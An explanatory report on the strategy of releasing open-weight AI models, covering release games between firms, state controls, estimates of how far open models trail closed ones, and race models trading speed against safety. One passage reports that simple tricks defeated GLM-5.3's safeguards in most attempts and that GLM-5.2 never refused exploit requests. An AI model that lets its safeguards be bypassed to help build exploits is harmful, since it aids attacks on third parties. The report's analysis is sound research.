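# How open-weight AI models change strategy between states and between firms

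## Open-weight models and the game theory needed to follow the cases

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer publishes the weights, the numbers learned in training, so that anyone can download, run and modify it. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private, and people can use the model only through a service run by the developer or a licensed host. The best-known models of late 2026, including Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT and Google's Gemini, are closed. The strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies such as Moonshot AI, Z.ai and DeepSeek.

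Publishing weights means giving away something that cost a great deal to make, and whether that benefits the publisher depends on what others do. A firm gains little by withholding a model if a rival is about to publish one just as good, and the same is true of a government that stops its own firms from publishing while foreign firms continue. Game theory is the mathematics of choices like these, in which each side's result depends on the other side's move.

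### What a download contains

A language model converts text into numbers and combines them with its weights, layer after layer, to calculate a probability for each possible next piece of text. Training adjusts the weights a little at a time to improve these predictions. The software that runs these calculations is short and widely known, so anyone who has the file of weights has the model for practical purposes.

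People who download an open-weight model do not have the means to make it again. Taboga (2026) points out in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* that the term "open-weight" does not imply that the training data or source code is public. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases, and none includes the description of its training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires.

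The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models, used both kinds of access in one evaluation. According to its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI sent its questions to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through cloud services. For GLM-5.2, an open-weight model made by Z.ai in Beijing, it downloaded the weights from the model-sharing site Hugging Face and ran them on its own cloud servers, so Z.ai had no part in the test and could not stop it.

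That loss of control is permanent, which makes release an irreversible move in strategic terms. A company that hosts its model can watch for misuse, ban a user, repair a safeguard or withdraw the model. It loses all these options once it publishes the weights, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai acknowledged it could not control how people modify or use GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, once the weights were public.

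Anyone who holds a model's weights can also remove its safeguards. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but further training can undo this. Often retraining isn't even necessary. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple tricks to defeat GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts. They work at Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but CAISI had already found that GLM-5.2 never refused a request to develop a software exploit. Looser safeguards can also help legitimate users. Axios reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate a security breach after American models refused the work.

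Downloading a model does not supply the hardware needed to run it. Kimi K3, a Moonshot model, has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte each, the parameters alone take up 2.8 terabytes, or the memory of about twenty of Nvidia's H200 data-centre chips. Someone also has to keep those chips working. Moonshot itself had to pause new subscriptions when demand exceeded its capacity, and Taboga concludes from this that weights alone do not make a service that can grow. Free weights are therefore worth most to players who already have data centres and engineers. Everyone else can pay a host to run the model, and competition among hosts keeps prices low. At advertised prices, AISI estimated the cost of one long hacking test at about $85 on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, $46 on GLM-5.2 and $1.19 on DeepSeek V4 Pro.

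### A game between two firms

Suppose that two firms, A and B, have equally good models and sell access to them. Each must decide, without knowing what the other will do, whether to withhold its weights or release them. Releasing draws users away from the rival, but it also costs subscription income, because other hosts can now sell the same model. The firms are the players, withholding and releasing are the moves, and the payoffs are what each firm ends up with. Here they are invented profits in billions of dollars, A's first:

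| | B withholds | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| **A withholds** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A releases** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

A's best response is the move that earns A the most, given what B does. If B withholds, A earns 3 by withholding and 4 by releasing, so its best response is to release. If B releases, A earns 1 by withholding and 2 by releasing, so its best response is again to release. B faces the same payoffs, so both firms release and each earns 2.

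That outcome is a Nash equilibrium, a set of moves from which no player gains by changing only its own move. A firm that went back to withholding by itself would drop from 2 to 1. It is also the only equilibrium in the table. When both withhold, either firm can go from 3 to 4 by releasing, and when only one releases, the other can go from 1 to 2 by releasing too. Yet both firms would prefer the 3 they would each get if both withheld. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, after a story about two prisoners who each do better by confessing, whatever the other does, but who both serve longer sentences if both confess than if both keep quiet.

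A small change in the payoffs can produce a different game. If a firm that releases alone earns 2.5 instead of 4, because its rival studies the weights and copies what works, then withholding becomes the best response to withholding, while releasing is still the best response to releasing. The game now has two equilibria, and the firms can stay in the better one, where both withhold, as long as each trusts the other to keep withholding. Calling the publication of weights a prisoner's dilemma is therefore a claim about payoffs, and it needs evidence.

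Real players are seldom equal, and they learn from one another. The leader is the firm or state ahead in capability, and a laggard is a player behind it. A spillover is what rivals gain from one player's release, such as the gain from the copying that cut the payoff from 4 to 2.5. Distillation is training one model on the outputs of another, usually a stronger one. It lets a laggard gain some of a closed model's ability by paying for its answers, without access to the weights.

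### What a state can do

Governments can change the payoffs with release restrictions, which are rules that stop or delay a developer's publication or export of its own model. If A's government fines A $2 billion for releasing, A's payoffs from release fall from 4 and 2 to 2 and 0, so A withholds whatever B does. B is abroad and pays no fine, so it releases and earns 4, while A earns 1, half of what it earned before the rule. If the same fine applied to both firms, both would withhold and earn 3 each. The one-sided rule might still be worth having if publication does harm that isn't reflected in the firms' profits, though it wouldn't keep B's weights off the internet.

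A use restriction instead forbids people in one country from using a model made elsewhere. A's government could bar its residents from using B's model, which would return some customers to A. The government can block a foreign company's website fairly easily, but finding a downloaded file on a private server is much harder. The restriction also doesn't affect customers in third countries.

An input control is a rule or safeguard that denies a rival what it needs to build models: chips, rented computing, or another model's outputs. It acts before the rival's model exists, so it doesn't require tracking down copies. It also has some leverage, because computing power is very unevenly spread. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that 72% of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. Whether scarcity on that scale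 keeps a rival from building a good enough model is partly a question of measurement.

### How far open-weight models trail

A substitute is another model that a user can turn to if the first is withheld. Whether a model is good enough to be a substitute depends on the task. Commey (2026) observes in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* that a model can replace another for finding software flaws even if it can't replace it for carrying out a whole intrusion. The gap between open-weight and closed models therefore varies by task, but most recent estimates put the best open-weight models three to eight months behind.

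The simplest way to measure how far an open-weight model trails closed ones is to take its score and look up when a closed model first reached it. Raschka (2026) did this in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, with a general index of ability on 3 December 2026. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese firm Moonshot, led the open-weight models with 337 points, against 368 for the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2. A closed model had first reached 337 points 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind, so by this measure the United States trails China in open weights by about three months.

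*Open-weight models*, a running list of findings from the research institute Epoch AI, gives similar look-back figures from Epoch's own indexes. Mozilla compared models by the length of the tasks they can complete, as measured by the evaluator METR.

CAISI scores models much as an exam scores students, giving each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ. The model's chance of success on the task is 1 / (1 + e^−(θ−δ)). Fitting this formula to all the results gives one ability score per model, on a scale where each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. CAISI (2026) scored DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1,260. GPT-5.5's odds of success are therefore about fourteen times higher, so on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

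AISI measured hacking ability with 70 short tasks, from novice to expert level, and with simulated networks that a model must attack from start to finish. Attacking one of these networks takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI considers the simulated networks weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry's October 2026 analysis for Epoch AI, uses an index of hacking ability.

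| Ability | Measured by | Open-weight model | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 |
| General | Epoch AI, May 2026 | Average of the best since January | 4 |
| General | CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 6 |
| General | CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 |
| Length of task | Mozilla, September 2026 | Open-weight models as a group | 4.4 |
| Furniture assembly from photographs | Epoch AI, September 2026 | Open-weight models as a group | 7 |
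| Hacking, short tasks | AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 4 |
| Hacking, simulated networks | AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 |
| Hacking | CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 4 |
| Hacking | Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 |

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of test. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek picked for its own report, V4 Pro looked about two months behind. CAISI fixed its test suite before seeing any results and included unpublished tasks. On that suite, V4 Pro was eight months behind. *How far behind are open models*, a comparison across 17 benchmarks, shows the same pattern, with a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test, or train on its answers by accident, and they decide which scores to advertise. Private tests are the better guide for a buyer with unfamiliar work to do.

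Easy tests also hide the gap. CAISI found that V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 both scored 96% on one set of competition mathematics problems, but GPT-5.5 scored 78% and V4 Pro 44% on rewriting a program in another language. Hard tests can show a difference in kind that an estimate of the gap in months would conceal. In UK AISI and CAISI's *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but never gained full control of a target in 41 attempts at building an exploit, while the best closed models did so in 20 of 41 on average.

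The lag also depends on when it is measured, because it grows by a day every day until the next open-weight release. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind a month later.

This makes it hard to tell whether the gap is closing. AISI found that the gap in hacking had narrowed from the six to ten months seen for most of 2025. But it warned that GLM-5.2's result did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the jump that closed models made in April 2026, and Barry's longer lag in October fits that warning. Epoch AI's average gap in general ability grew from about three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) add in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that any one set of benchmarks suits a particular period, so using a single set to compare models across several years can mislead.

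Another difficulty is that Raschka counts only closed models that the public could use, and notes that the companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. When Anthropic announced its Mythos Preview model in April 2026, for example, it gave access only to selected defenders. This doesn't matter to a customer choosing among the models on sale, but three months is probably too low an estimate for a government that wants to know how far its own laboratories are behind a rival's.

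## Race models in which going faster means taking less care

Testing an AI model and fixing the problems found uses up part of a developer's lead. A developer far ahead can spend a few months on this, but one with a rival close behind has less time to spare. Game theorists have modelled this trade-off in several ways, adapting economists' older work on patent races. Their work is relevant to open weights because a release can change how close the rivals are, how many there are, and how much each stands to lose by coming second.

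### A race between capability and caution

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) sets out the model that most of the others here start from.

Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability c, a number between 0 and some maximum µ, with every value equally likely. A team can't change its capability, but it chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score finishes first. Its AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, whatever safety levels the other teams chose.

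A team gets 1 for winning without a disaster and 1 − e for losing to a rival whose AI works. If there is a disaster, everyone gets 0. Armstrong and colleagues call e "enmity". At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it minds a rival's success as much as a disaster. Enmity in this sense can be high even between friendly firms, if the first to finish takes the whole market. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which models a mutual moratorium, calls the same quantity "winner's advantage", a more neutral name.

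The easiest case to solve is when every team knows every other team's capability. In that case, only the two most capable teams matter. Let Δ be the leader's capability minus the second team's, and suppose the leader has chosen safety s.

1. To finish first, the laggard must make up Δ by taking less care, so its own safety must be below s − Δ.
2. If it does this, it wins, and its payoff is its own safety, just under s − Δ.
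3. If it doesn't, the leader wins, and the laggard's payoff is (1 − e)s.
4. Overtaking therefore pays when s − Δ > (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s > Δ/e.

The leader's payoff from winning is s, so it takes as much care as it can without tempting the laggard to overtake. That level is Δ/e, or 1 if Δ/e is greater than 1:

winner's safety = min(1, Δ/e)

This agrees with the formula in the paper. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds that the laggard's safety in equilibrium is (1 − e) times the leader's. When Δ is less than e, this makes the two scores equal, so the leader would lose its lead if it took any more care.

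Suppose that e is 0.5. With a lead of 0.4, the winner's safety is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8, and the chance of disaster is 20%. With a lead of 0.1, the winner's safety is 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. In the second case, the laggard could win by cutting its own safety to 0.1, which is worth 0.1 to it. Losing to a leader with a safety of 0.2 is worth half of 0.2, which is also 0.1, so the laggard is indifferent between the two.

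Now suppose that a release cuts the lead from 0.4 to 0.1 but also lowers e from 0.5 to 0.1, because the rivals expect to share in whatever the winner builds. Safety is then 1, up from 0.8 before the release. When safety starts below 1, a release avoids lowering it only if e shrinks at least in proportion to the lead. In this example, e would have to fall to at most 0.125 to keep safety from dropping below 0.8.

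### What a release would change

The teams in this model choose only how careful to be, not whether to publish their work. Applying it to open weights is therefore an inference, and the result depends on which parameter a release is assumed to change. Mladenovic and colleagues have built a race model in which players choose whether to release their AI models openly.

Open-weight releases would most obviously change the size of the lead, but the effect depends on who publishes. If the leader releases its best model, its lead shrinks to whatever it has built since. If a laggard releases its best model, the gap between first and second place may not change. Today's strongest open-weight models come from laggards, and in the race model their releases make the leader less careful only if they help the second-place team.

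Release might also bring in more teams. When capabilities are public, an entrant matters only if it becomes one of the top two, and the more entrants there are, the more likely it is that one of them will. The average gap between the top two is µ/(n + 1) for n teams, so going from two teams to five halves it. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar result through a different mechanism, in which firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts resources towards speed. Past a critical market size, firms keep racing even though they expect to be worse off if they succeed. A release differs somewhat from such a split because the publisher keeps what it releases.

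Openness might make the race safer by lowering e, the enmity between competitors. Armstrong and colleagues list "sharing technologies or discoveries" among the ways to reduce enmity. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) shows most clearly how e could fall. It adds to the same model a pledge that the winner will give a share of its profits to good causes. If every firm values those causes as much as its own profits, a pledge of half the profits halves the effective e. With e at 0.5 and a lead of 0.1, that would raise safety from 0.2 to 0.4.

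That works because the pledge covers the prize itself. A firm that publishes this year's weights but keeps next year's isn't sharing the prize. Its lead shrinks, but e hardly changes because its rivals would still lose nearly as much if it won.

### What the rivals know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the race for teams that know less. If nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, all teams choose the same safety level s. Cutting s by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning rather than losing is worth s × e. The cut also lowers the team's expected payoff by ε/n, because the team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case the cut makes a disaster more likely by ε. The gain equals the loss when s = µ/(en), again with a maximum of 1. If each team knows only its own capability, a team with capability c chooses s = c/(en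 − e + 1), up to the same maximum, so the weakest teams take the most risk.

These are the chances of disaster that the formulas give for three sample races:

| What each team knows | 2 teams, e = 0.5, µ = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5, µ = 0.5 | 2 teams, e = 1, µ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 25% |
| Its own capability | 78% | 86% | 50% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 83% | 52% |

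In all three cases, the race is safest when teams know neither their own capabilities nor their rivals'. Whether it is safer for teams to know only their own capabilities or everyone's depends on the race. If each team knows only its own, the winner is reckless only if it is weak, and a weak team wins only if all the others are weaker. If teams know everyone's, the winner is reckless whenever the runner-up is close, even if both are strong.

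A release makes capabilities more public, because anyone can test the model. So it matters whether this is a good thing outside the special case in which the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues put luck into the race. If k is a state's capability minus its safety, then state i beats state j with probability

exp(m·kᵢ) / (exp(m·kᵢ) + exp(m·kⱼ))

The number m is the race's decisiveness. A state whose k is 0.1 higher wins 52% of the time when m is 1, 65% when m is 6 and 99% when m is 50. Armstrong and colleagues' race is the extreme case in which m is infinite.

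Decisive races, in which small differences determine the winner, are usually more dangerous because a small cut in safety greatly improves the odds of winning. Decisiveness also determines whether public knowledge helps. States that learn they are far apart compete less, while states that learn they are close cut their precautions sharply. The first effect is stronger when luck plays a large part, so public knowledge is then safer than private knowledge, but it is more dangerous in decisive races. In the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, with e at 0.9 and µ at 1.44, the switch comes at about m = 6.

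They expect low decisiveness early in a field's life and high decisiveness when a new technology is an iteration of an existing one. Successive versions of a language model look more like the second case, which would make openness about capabilities riskier now than it was ten years ago. But secrecy is dangerous too. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a firm that can hide its progress for longer builds a bigger lead before its rival can respond, so it is more tempted to break an informal slowdown.

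One of their extensions fits open weights better than the basic model does. In it, the loser can also cause a disaster, as a laggard might by deploying a powerful downloaded model. Each state then benefits less from its own caution, so it takes less care. If winner and loser contribute equally to overall safety and e is 0.9, states that know neither their own capability nor their rivals' choose a safety level 45% lower than when only the winner's care matters, provided both levels are below the maximum of 1.

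Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their results with four episodes from the Cold War. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States rushed to build its own. By 1961 the United States had 40 and learned that the Soviet Union had 4. The space race is their example of a close race with public capabilities, South Africa's secret nuclear programme of a close race with private ones, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty of laggards who know they are far behind and stay out. With one hand-picked case for each combination, the episodes illustrate the mechanism but don't test it. The missile and space cases are mostly evidence of haste and don't show that anyone skipped a precaution.

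The treaty also differs from an open-weight release because it gave states civilian technology in exchange for giving up nuclear weapons, whereas someone who downloads a model's weights doesn't promise not to race. Emery-Xu and colleagues recommend agreements like the treaty, which would share technology with weak laggards so that they don't race.

### When a laggard gambles

In the models of Armstrong and colleagues and Emery-Xu and colleagues, each player makes one choice and the race ends. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a draft marked as preliminary, lets players wait. Two states have knowledge levels from 1 to 3, and each has a fixed chance of moving up a level in each round. A state can deploy the most powerful version of the technology it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or wait. At level 3, the technology is completely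 safe and certain to work. A state gets 0 if it wins and −e if it loses, and both get −1 if there is a disaster.

They then compare a race in which a laggard at level 1 faces a leader at level 2 with a race in which both are at level 2. The result turns on e multiplied by the performance of level-1 technology, which is roughly its chance of settling the race at once:

- If the product is low, no more than twice the risk of deploying the weaker, better-understood version, nobody takes any risk in either race.
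- If it is moderate, the laggard waits. Should it catch up, both states deploy a weaker version, so the tie is the more dangerous position.
- If it is high, the laggard deploys at once, at the limit of what it understands. Should it catch up instead, it can get the same performance more safely, so the tie is less dangerous.

Stafford and colleagues prove this only for certain ranges of the other numbers, and they assume that the states settle on the least dangerous equilibrium. Even so, the result contradicts the simple rule that closer races are more dangerous. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a laggard can catch up only by being careless, but here it can also catch up by learning. Once level, it has a fair chance of reaching the safe version first.

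Stafford and colleagues briefly consider what would happen if great powers could no longer keep secrets from each other. They have spying in mind, but the same reasoning applies to publication. Openness would make two bitter rivals more careful if it brought them level, but it could greatly increase the risk if it turned a hopeless laggard into a capable one. Today's open weights look more like the second case. A state that downloads the best of them goes from far behind to a few months behind, which is close enough to gamble but too far back to feel safe waiting. However, nobody knows how many months correspond to one level in the race model, and a state that can run an AI model may still be unable to build the next one.

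The same model gives a reason for caution about publishing safety improvements. In one example, e is 0.3 and one state is behind. If deploying the most powerful version carries a disaster risk above about 20%, both states hold off, at least until the state that is behind catches up. Below about 17%, both deploy it immediately. Engineers who reduced the risk from 21% to 16% would therefore make a disaster more likely overall. Larger improvements do help, because once both states are deploying anyway, each further reduction in risk makes a disaster less likely.

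### Openness now and openness later

Bostrom (2017), in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, makes the broadest argument about sharing AI, but without a formal model. He mostly uses "openness" to mean publishing source code, algorithms and research insights as soon as possible. Publishing weights is different because it gives others a model's abilities without explaining how to produce them, but much of his argument still applies.

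Bostrom thinks openness is good in the short run. One person's use of software doesn't leave less for others, so free access spreads existing techniques at almost no cost. In the longer run, firms that can't profit from their discoveries might make fewer of them. Bostrom thinks some incentive would remain, because a firm that publishes still has a head start, can sell related services, and can attract researchers who want their work to be seen. He concludes that one laboratory's decision to be more open would probably speed up progress and do some good, while a rule forcing openness on everyone could help or hurt.

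Bostrom worries about the final stages of a race to build AI that far exceeds human ability. If everyone has the same algorithms, developers differ mainly in computing power and data, and more of them are near the front. The leader then loses the option of pausing. Bostrom imagines a safety mechanism that takes six months to design and test after the rest of the system is finished, or one that makes the system run a hundred times slower. A leader that is far enough ahead can accept either, but in a tight race it would lose first place to someone less careful. By several of the estimates above, open-weight models lag closed ones by about six months, so a leader that paused for that long might find that a free equivalent of its model had been released in the meantime.

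But openness also makes it less likely that a small group will monopolise the benefits of AI, and it lets outsiders look for flaws that a developer would rather not see. A commitment to share can also make the race less tense, because developers who expect to benefit fully from a rival's success have less reason to hurry. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, this corresponds to a lower e.

Bostrom identifies a flaw in trying to get the best of both by publishing early, when what leaks out would have spread anyway, and stopping when the race becomes dangerous. If a developer can stop sharing whenever it likes, its rivals have no reason to count on a share of the final prize, so e does not change. Open weights have this weakness because a publisher can always withhold its next model, even though each release is irreversible.

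The balance depends partly on whose interests count. Someone who cares mainly about people alive today has a strong reason to want faster progress, because they might otherwise not live to see its benefits. Someone who gives equal weight to future generations will care more about the risk of a catastrophe that prevents those generations from existing. For this reason, Bostrom treats openness about source code and science as a hard question, but he favours openness about safety techniques and developers' goals under either view. Stafford and colleagues' result that small safety improvements can backfire is a reason to be less confident than he is about sharing safety techniques.

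### An experiment with paid players

All of these models assume that players calculate correctly. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had people play a similar race. They recruited 471 participants online and analysed the choices of 338, from 172 pairs. Each participant played a company racing against one other company. In every round, each participant chose either Safe, which moved them forward 1 step, or Unsafe, which moved them forward 1.5 steps and also earned more that round. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

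Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize. The winner's chance of losing all their earnings was the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Even with the 90% maximum, players had a strong temptation to choose Unsafe. In a nine-round race against someone who always chose Safe, a single Unsafe choice would turn a tie worth 50 points into a win worth 100, with only a 10% chance of losing everything.

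| Maximum risk | Participants | Unsafe choices from round 2 on |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64.0% |
| 60% | 105 | 55.8% |
| 90% | 136 | 56.4% |

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, but the difference between the groups was −0.03 standard deviations (Cohen's d), which is practically nothing. Their other main prediction, that people's appetite for risk would influence how often they chose Unsafe, also failed. They added the 10% group after seeing how people behaved in the first two. It differed from the 60% group by 0.34 standard deviations and from the 90% group by 0.32, which are fairly small effects.

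In a post hoc analysis, the best predictor of an Unsafe choice was the opponent's previous move. A player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had just done so, after allowing for the player's own last move and position in the race.

The evidence for the title's claim that falling behind drives unsafe development is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was ahead reduced their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter, but this was statistically significant only when the analysis also included the player's first move. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe themselves, those ahead were estimated to be slightly more likely to choose it again. Averaged over all situations, players who were ahead chose Unsafe slightly more often. The claim is therefore a hypothesis to test in the next experiment.

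The most useful result for states is how players responded to their opponent's last move. It suggests that a government that sees a rival taking less care may follow, even if it wouldn't have gone first. But the players were individuals deciding within two minutes over a couple of pounds, while governments decide through institutions and have much more at stake. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), a follow-up with AI models as the players, found that the models behaved more extremely than people, so the pattern may not hold for other kinds of player.

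The experiment also differed from the formal models in who could be hurt. A setback hurt only the winner who had taken the risk, whereas a disaster in the models hurts everyone. Because every participant faced one rival under the same rules, the data can't show whether more competition makes people less careful. Participants also couldn't publish anything. To learn how a release affects caution, an experimenter would have to let the leading player give the other a step.

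## A race model in which players choose whether to open their models

In the race models above, players choose only how careful to be. *Why Open Source?* (Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel, 2026) leaves safety out of the race and lets each player, a firm or a country, choose whether to open its AI model.

One assumption of the race model is that opening an AI model helps both its publisher and the publisher's rivals. Outside developers fix bugs and build extensions, and the publisher gains a good reputation, which makes it easier to recruit. But rivals can also study the published model and build on it.

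### Positions and payoffs

The model describes each player with these quantities:

- d is the player's baseline, the position it would reach by its own work if nobody opened anything.
- δ is what the player gains by opening its own model.
- Δ is the spillover from one player's opening to a particular rival. (In the previous section Δ stood for the size of a lead.)
- a is the player's choice, 1 for open and 0 for closed.

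Player i's final position is its baseline plus everything it gains from its own release and from other players' releases. Here Δⱼᵢ is what i gains when j opens:

positionᵢ = dᵢ + δᵢaᵢ + (sum over all rivals j of Δⱼᵢaⱼ)

The payoff is relative. A player subtracts the position of its best rival from its own:

payoffᵢ = positionᵢ − (highest position among i's rivals)

Opening therefore pays when it moves a player up by more than it moves up the best rival. Let Bᵢ(1) be the position of i's best rival if i opens and Bᵢ(0) the same position if i stays closed, with everyone else's choices fixed. Then i's best response is to open if

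δᵢ ≥ Bᵢ(1) − Bᵢ(0)

and to stay closed if δᵢ is smaller than that. If the two sides are equal, i is indifferent. In equilibrium, every player follows this rule.

The condition is awkward to apply because the best rival may be a different player in the two cases. But the best rival's position rises by at least i's smallest spillover and at most i's largest, so a player should always open if its δ is larger than every spillover it gives, and always stay closed if its δ is smaller than every spillover it gives. Mladenovic and colleagues state this rule too, but the subscripts in their published formula are swapped, so it compares δ with the spillovers the player receives from its rivals instead of those it gives them.

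### A leader and a laggard

Suppose a leader has a baseline of 10 and a laggard has 7. Each would gain 2 by opening. The leader's model would give the laggard 4, and the laggard's would give the leader 1. These invented numbers lead to the following positions, with the leader's first:

| | Laggard closed | Laggard open |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader closed** | 10, 7 (lead of 3) | 11, 9 (lead of 2) |
| **Leader open** | 12, 11 (lead of 1) | 13, 13 (no lead) |

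Opening its model reduces the leader's lead by 2 points whatever the laggard does, so the leader stays closed. The laggard gains 2 points by opening and gives away 1, so it opens. In equilibrium the gap falls from 3 to 2. The formula with the swapped subscripts would predict an open leader and a closed laggard, but in that case the leader could raise its lead from 1 to 3 by closing.

This resembles today's market, where the leaders keep their models closed and the laggards open theirs. Mladenovic and colleagues explain the pattern by asking which player would open its model first if all were closed. They expect a weak player to do so, because the leaders would learn little from its model while it would still gain contributors and reputation.

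The baselines, however, do not affect the two-player result. Both players would still make the same choices even if the leader's baseline were 100. The laggard opens because it gives away less than it gains, and the claim that a player who is behind gives little away is an extra assumption about Δ.

An older model of research competition offers some support for that assumption. In Gill (2004), *Strategic Disclosure of Intermediate Research Results*, a follower who sees the leader's results can close a fraction s of the gap between them, while a follower whose own results are better gains nothing. Under that rule, the laggard in the example would open its model because doing so would give the leader nothing. The leader would give away 3s by opening, so it would stay closed only if the laggard could absorb more than two-thirds of its lead. If its lead were 1, the leader would give away less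 than 1 and would open. The rule thus supports the prediction about laggards, but it makes a leader's choice depend on the size of its lead and how easily others can absorb it. It also rules out the spillover of 4 in the table, which is larger than the whole lead.

The laggard's motive for opening its model also depends on the payoff. Mladenovic and colleagues call their race winner-takes-all, but their payoff rewards every point of margin, so finishing 2 points behind is better than finishing 3 behind. If only first place counted, the laggard would have no reason to open its model, because it would lose to a closed leader either way.

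### Adding a third player

Call the leader A and the laggard B, and add a firm C with a baseline of 12. C would gain 2 by opening and would give each rival 4, so it stays closed. B gives each rival 1, so it still opens. A gives B 4, as before, but gives C only 1. With B open and C closed, A faces this choice:

| | A's position | B's position | C's position | A's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A closed** | 11 | 9 | 13 | −2 |
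| **A open** | 13 | 13 | 14 | −1 |

A now opens its model. A and B gain as much from the release as before, but A's best rival is now C, which gains only 1. A firm can therefore reverse its policy because another player has moved ahead or fallen back. This is one possible explanation for Meta's change from giving Llama away to withholding a later model.

A small difference in C's baseline can change A's decision. A would open its model if C's baseline were 10.5 but keep it closed if the baseline were 9.5, because the release would then lift B past C and raise the best rival's position by 2.5. Mladenovic and colleagues warn that their condition is highly sensitive to errors in any of the numbers.

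A third player can also stop a laggard from opening its model. In the earlier example, a closed leader is at 10 and a laggard is at 7. If a closed firm at 9 joins them and would gain 4 from the laggard's model, opening would lift that firm to 13 and make it the laggard's best rival. The laggard would gain 2, but its best rival's position would rise by 3, from 10 to 13, so the laggard stays closed.

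### Partial openness and the search for equilibria

In a second version of the model, a can be any number from 0 to 1. Mladenovic and colleagues give open weights as an example of partial opening, since the publisher may withhold its data and training code. All gains are proportional to a, so opening halfway brings half of δ and half of each Δ. This version always has an equilibrium in which nobody chooses at random.

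With two players, partial opening adds nothing unless δ and Δ are equal, because if the first step towards openness raises a player's payoff, so does every later one. With three players, a firm may stop partway. Suppose C's baseline is 10. As A opens, it gains on C, but B rises faster than both A and C. A's best choice is to open two-thirds of the way, where B draws level with C and A is 0.67 ahead of both. If A opened fully or not at all, its payoff would be 0.

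The idea is plausible, but it includes no method for assigning a number to a release of weights. Releasing weights without training data might give rivals nearly everything they want but outside contributors only half of what they need. In that case δ and Δ would not shrink together, and the formula would not apply.

Mladenovic and colleagues prove that, in the all-or-nothing version, it is NP-hard to decide whether there is an equilibrium in which at least one player opens its model, so no known method is fast for every large race. Their proof uses releases that set some rivals back, so it doesn't settle how hard the problem is when every spillover is positive. This hardly matters for a race among a few AI firms, because ten players have only 1,024 combinations of choices and a computer can check them all.

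They also show how to formulate both versions as mixed-integer programs, optimisation problems in which some variables must be whole numbers, so that standard software can solve them. In the all-or-nothing version, the published inequality that should enforce equilibrium points the wrong way, and its sign must be reversed. As published, it rules out the true equilibrium in the two-player example and allows the opposite one.

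### Whether equilibrium gives the most progress

Mladenovic and colleagues then ask when self-interested choices maximize total scientific progress, measured as the sum of all players' positions. Their Corollary 3 states that an equilibrium maximizes this sum if and only if each player opens its model exactly when its own gain is at least as large as the rise in its best rival's position.

That condition is the same as the equilibrium condition, so the corollary implies that practically every equilibrium maximises total progress. The two-player example contradicts this. The leader stays closed because 2 is less than 4, and the laggard opens because 2 is more than 1, as the corollary requires. Total progress is 11 + 9 = 20, but it would be 26 if both opened.

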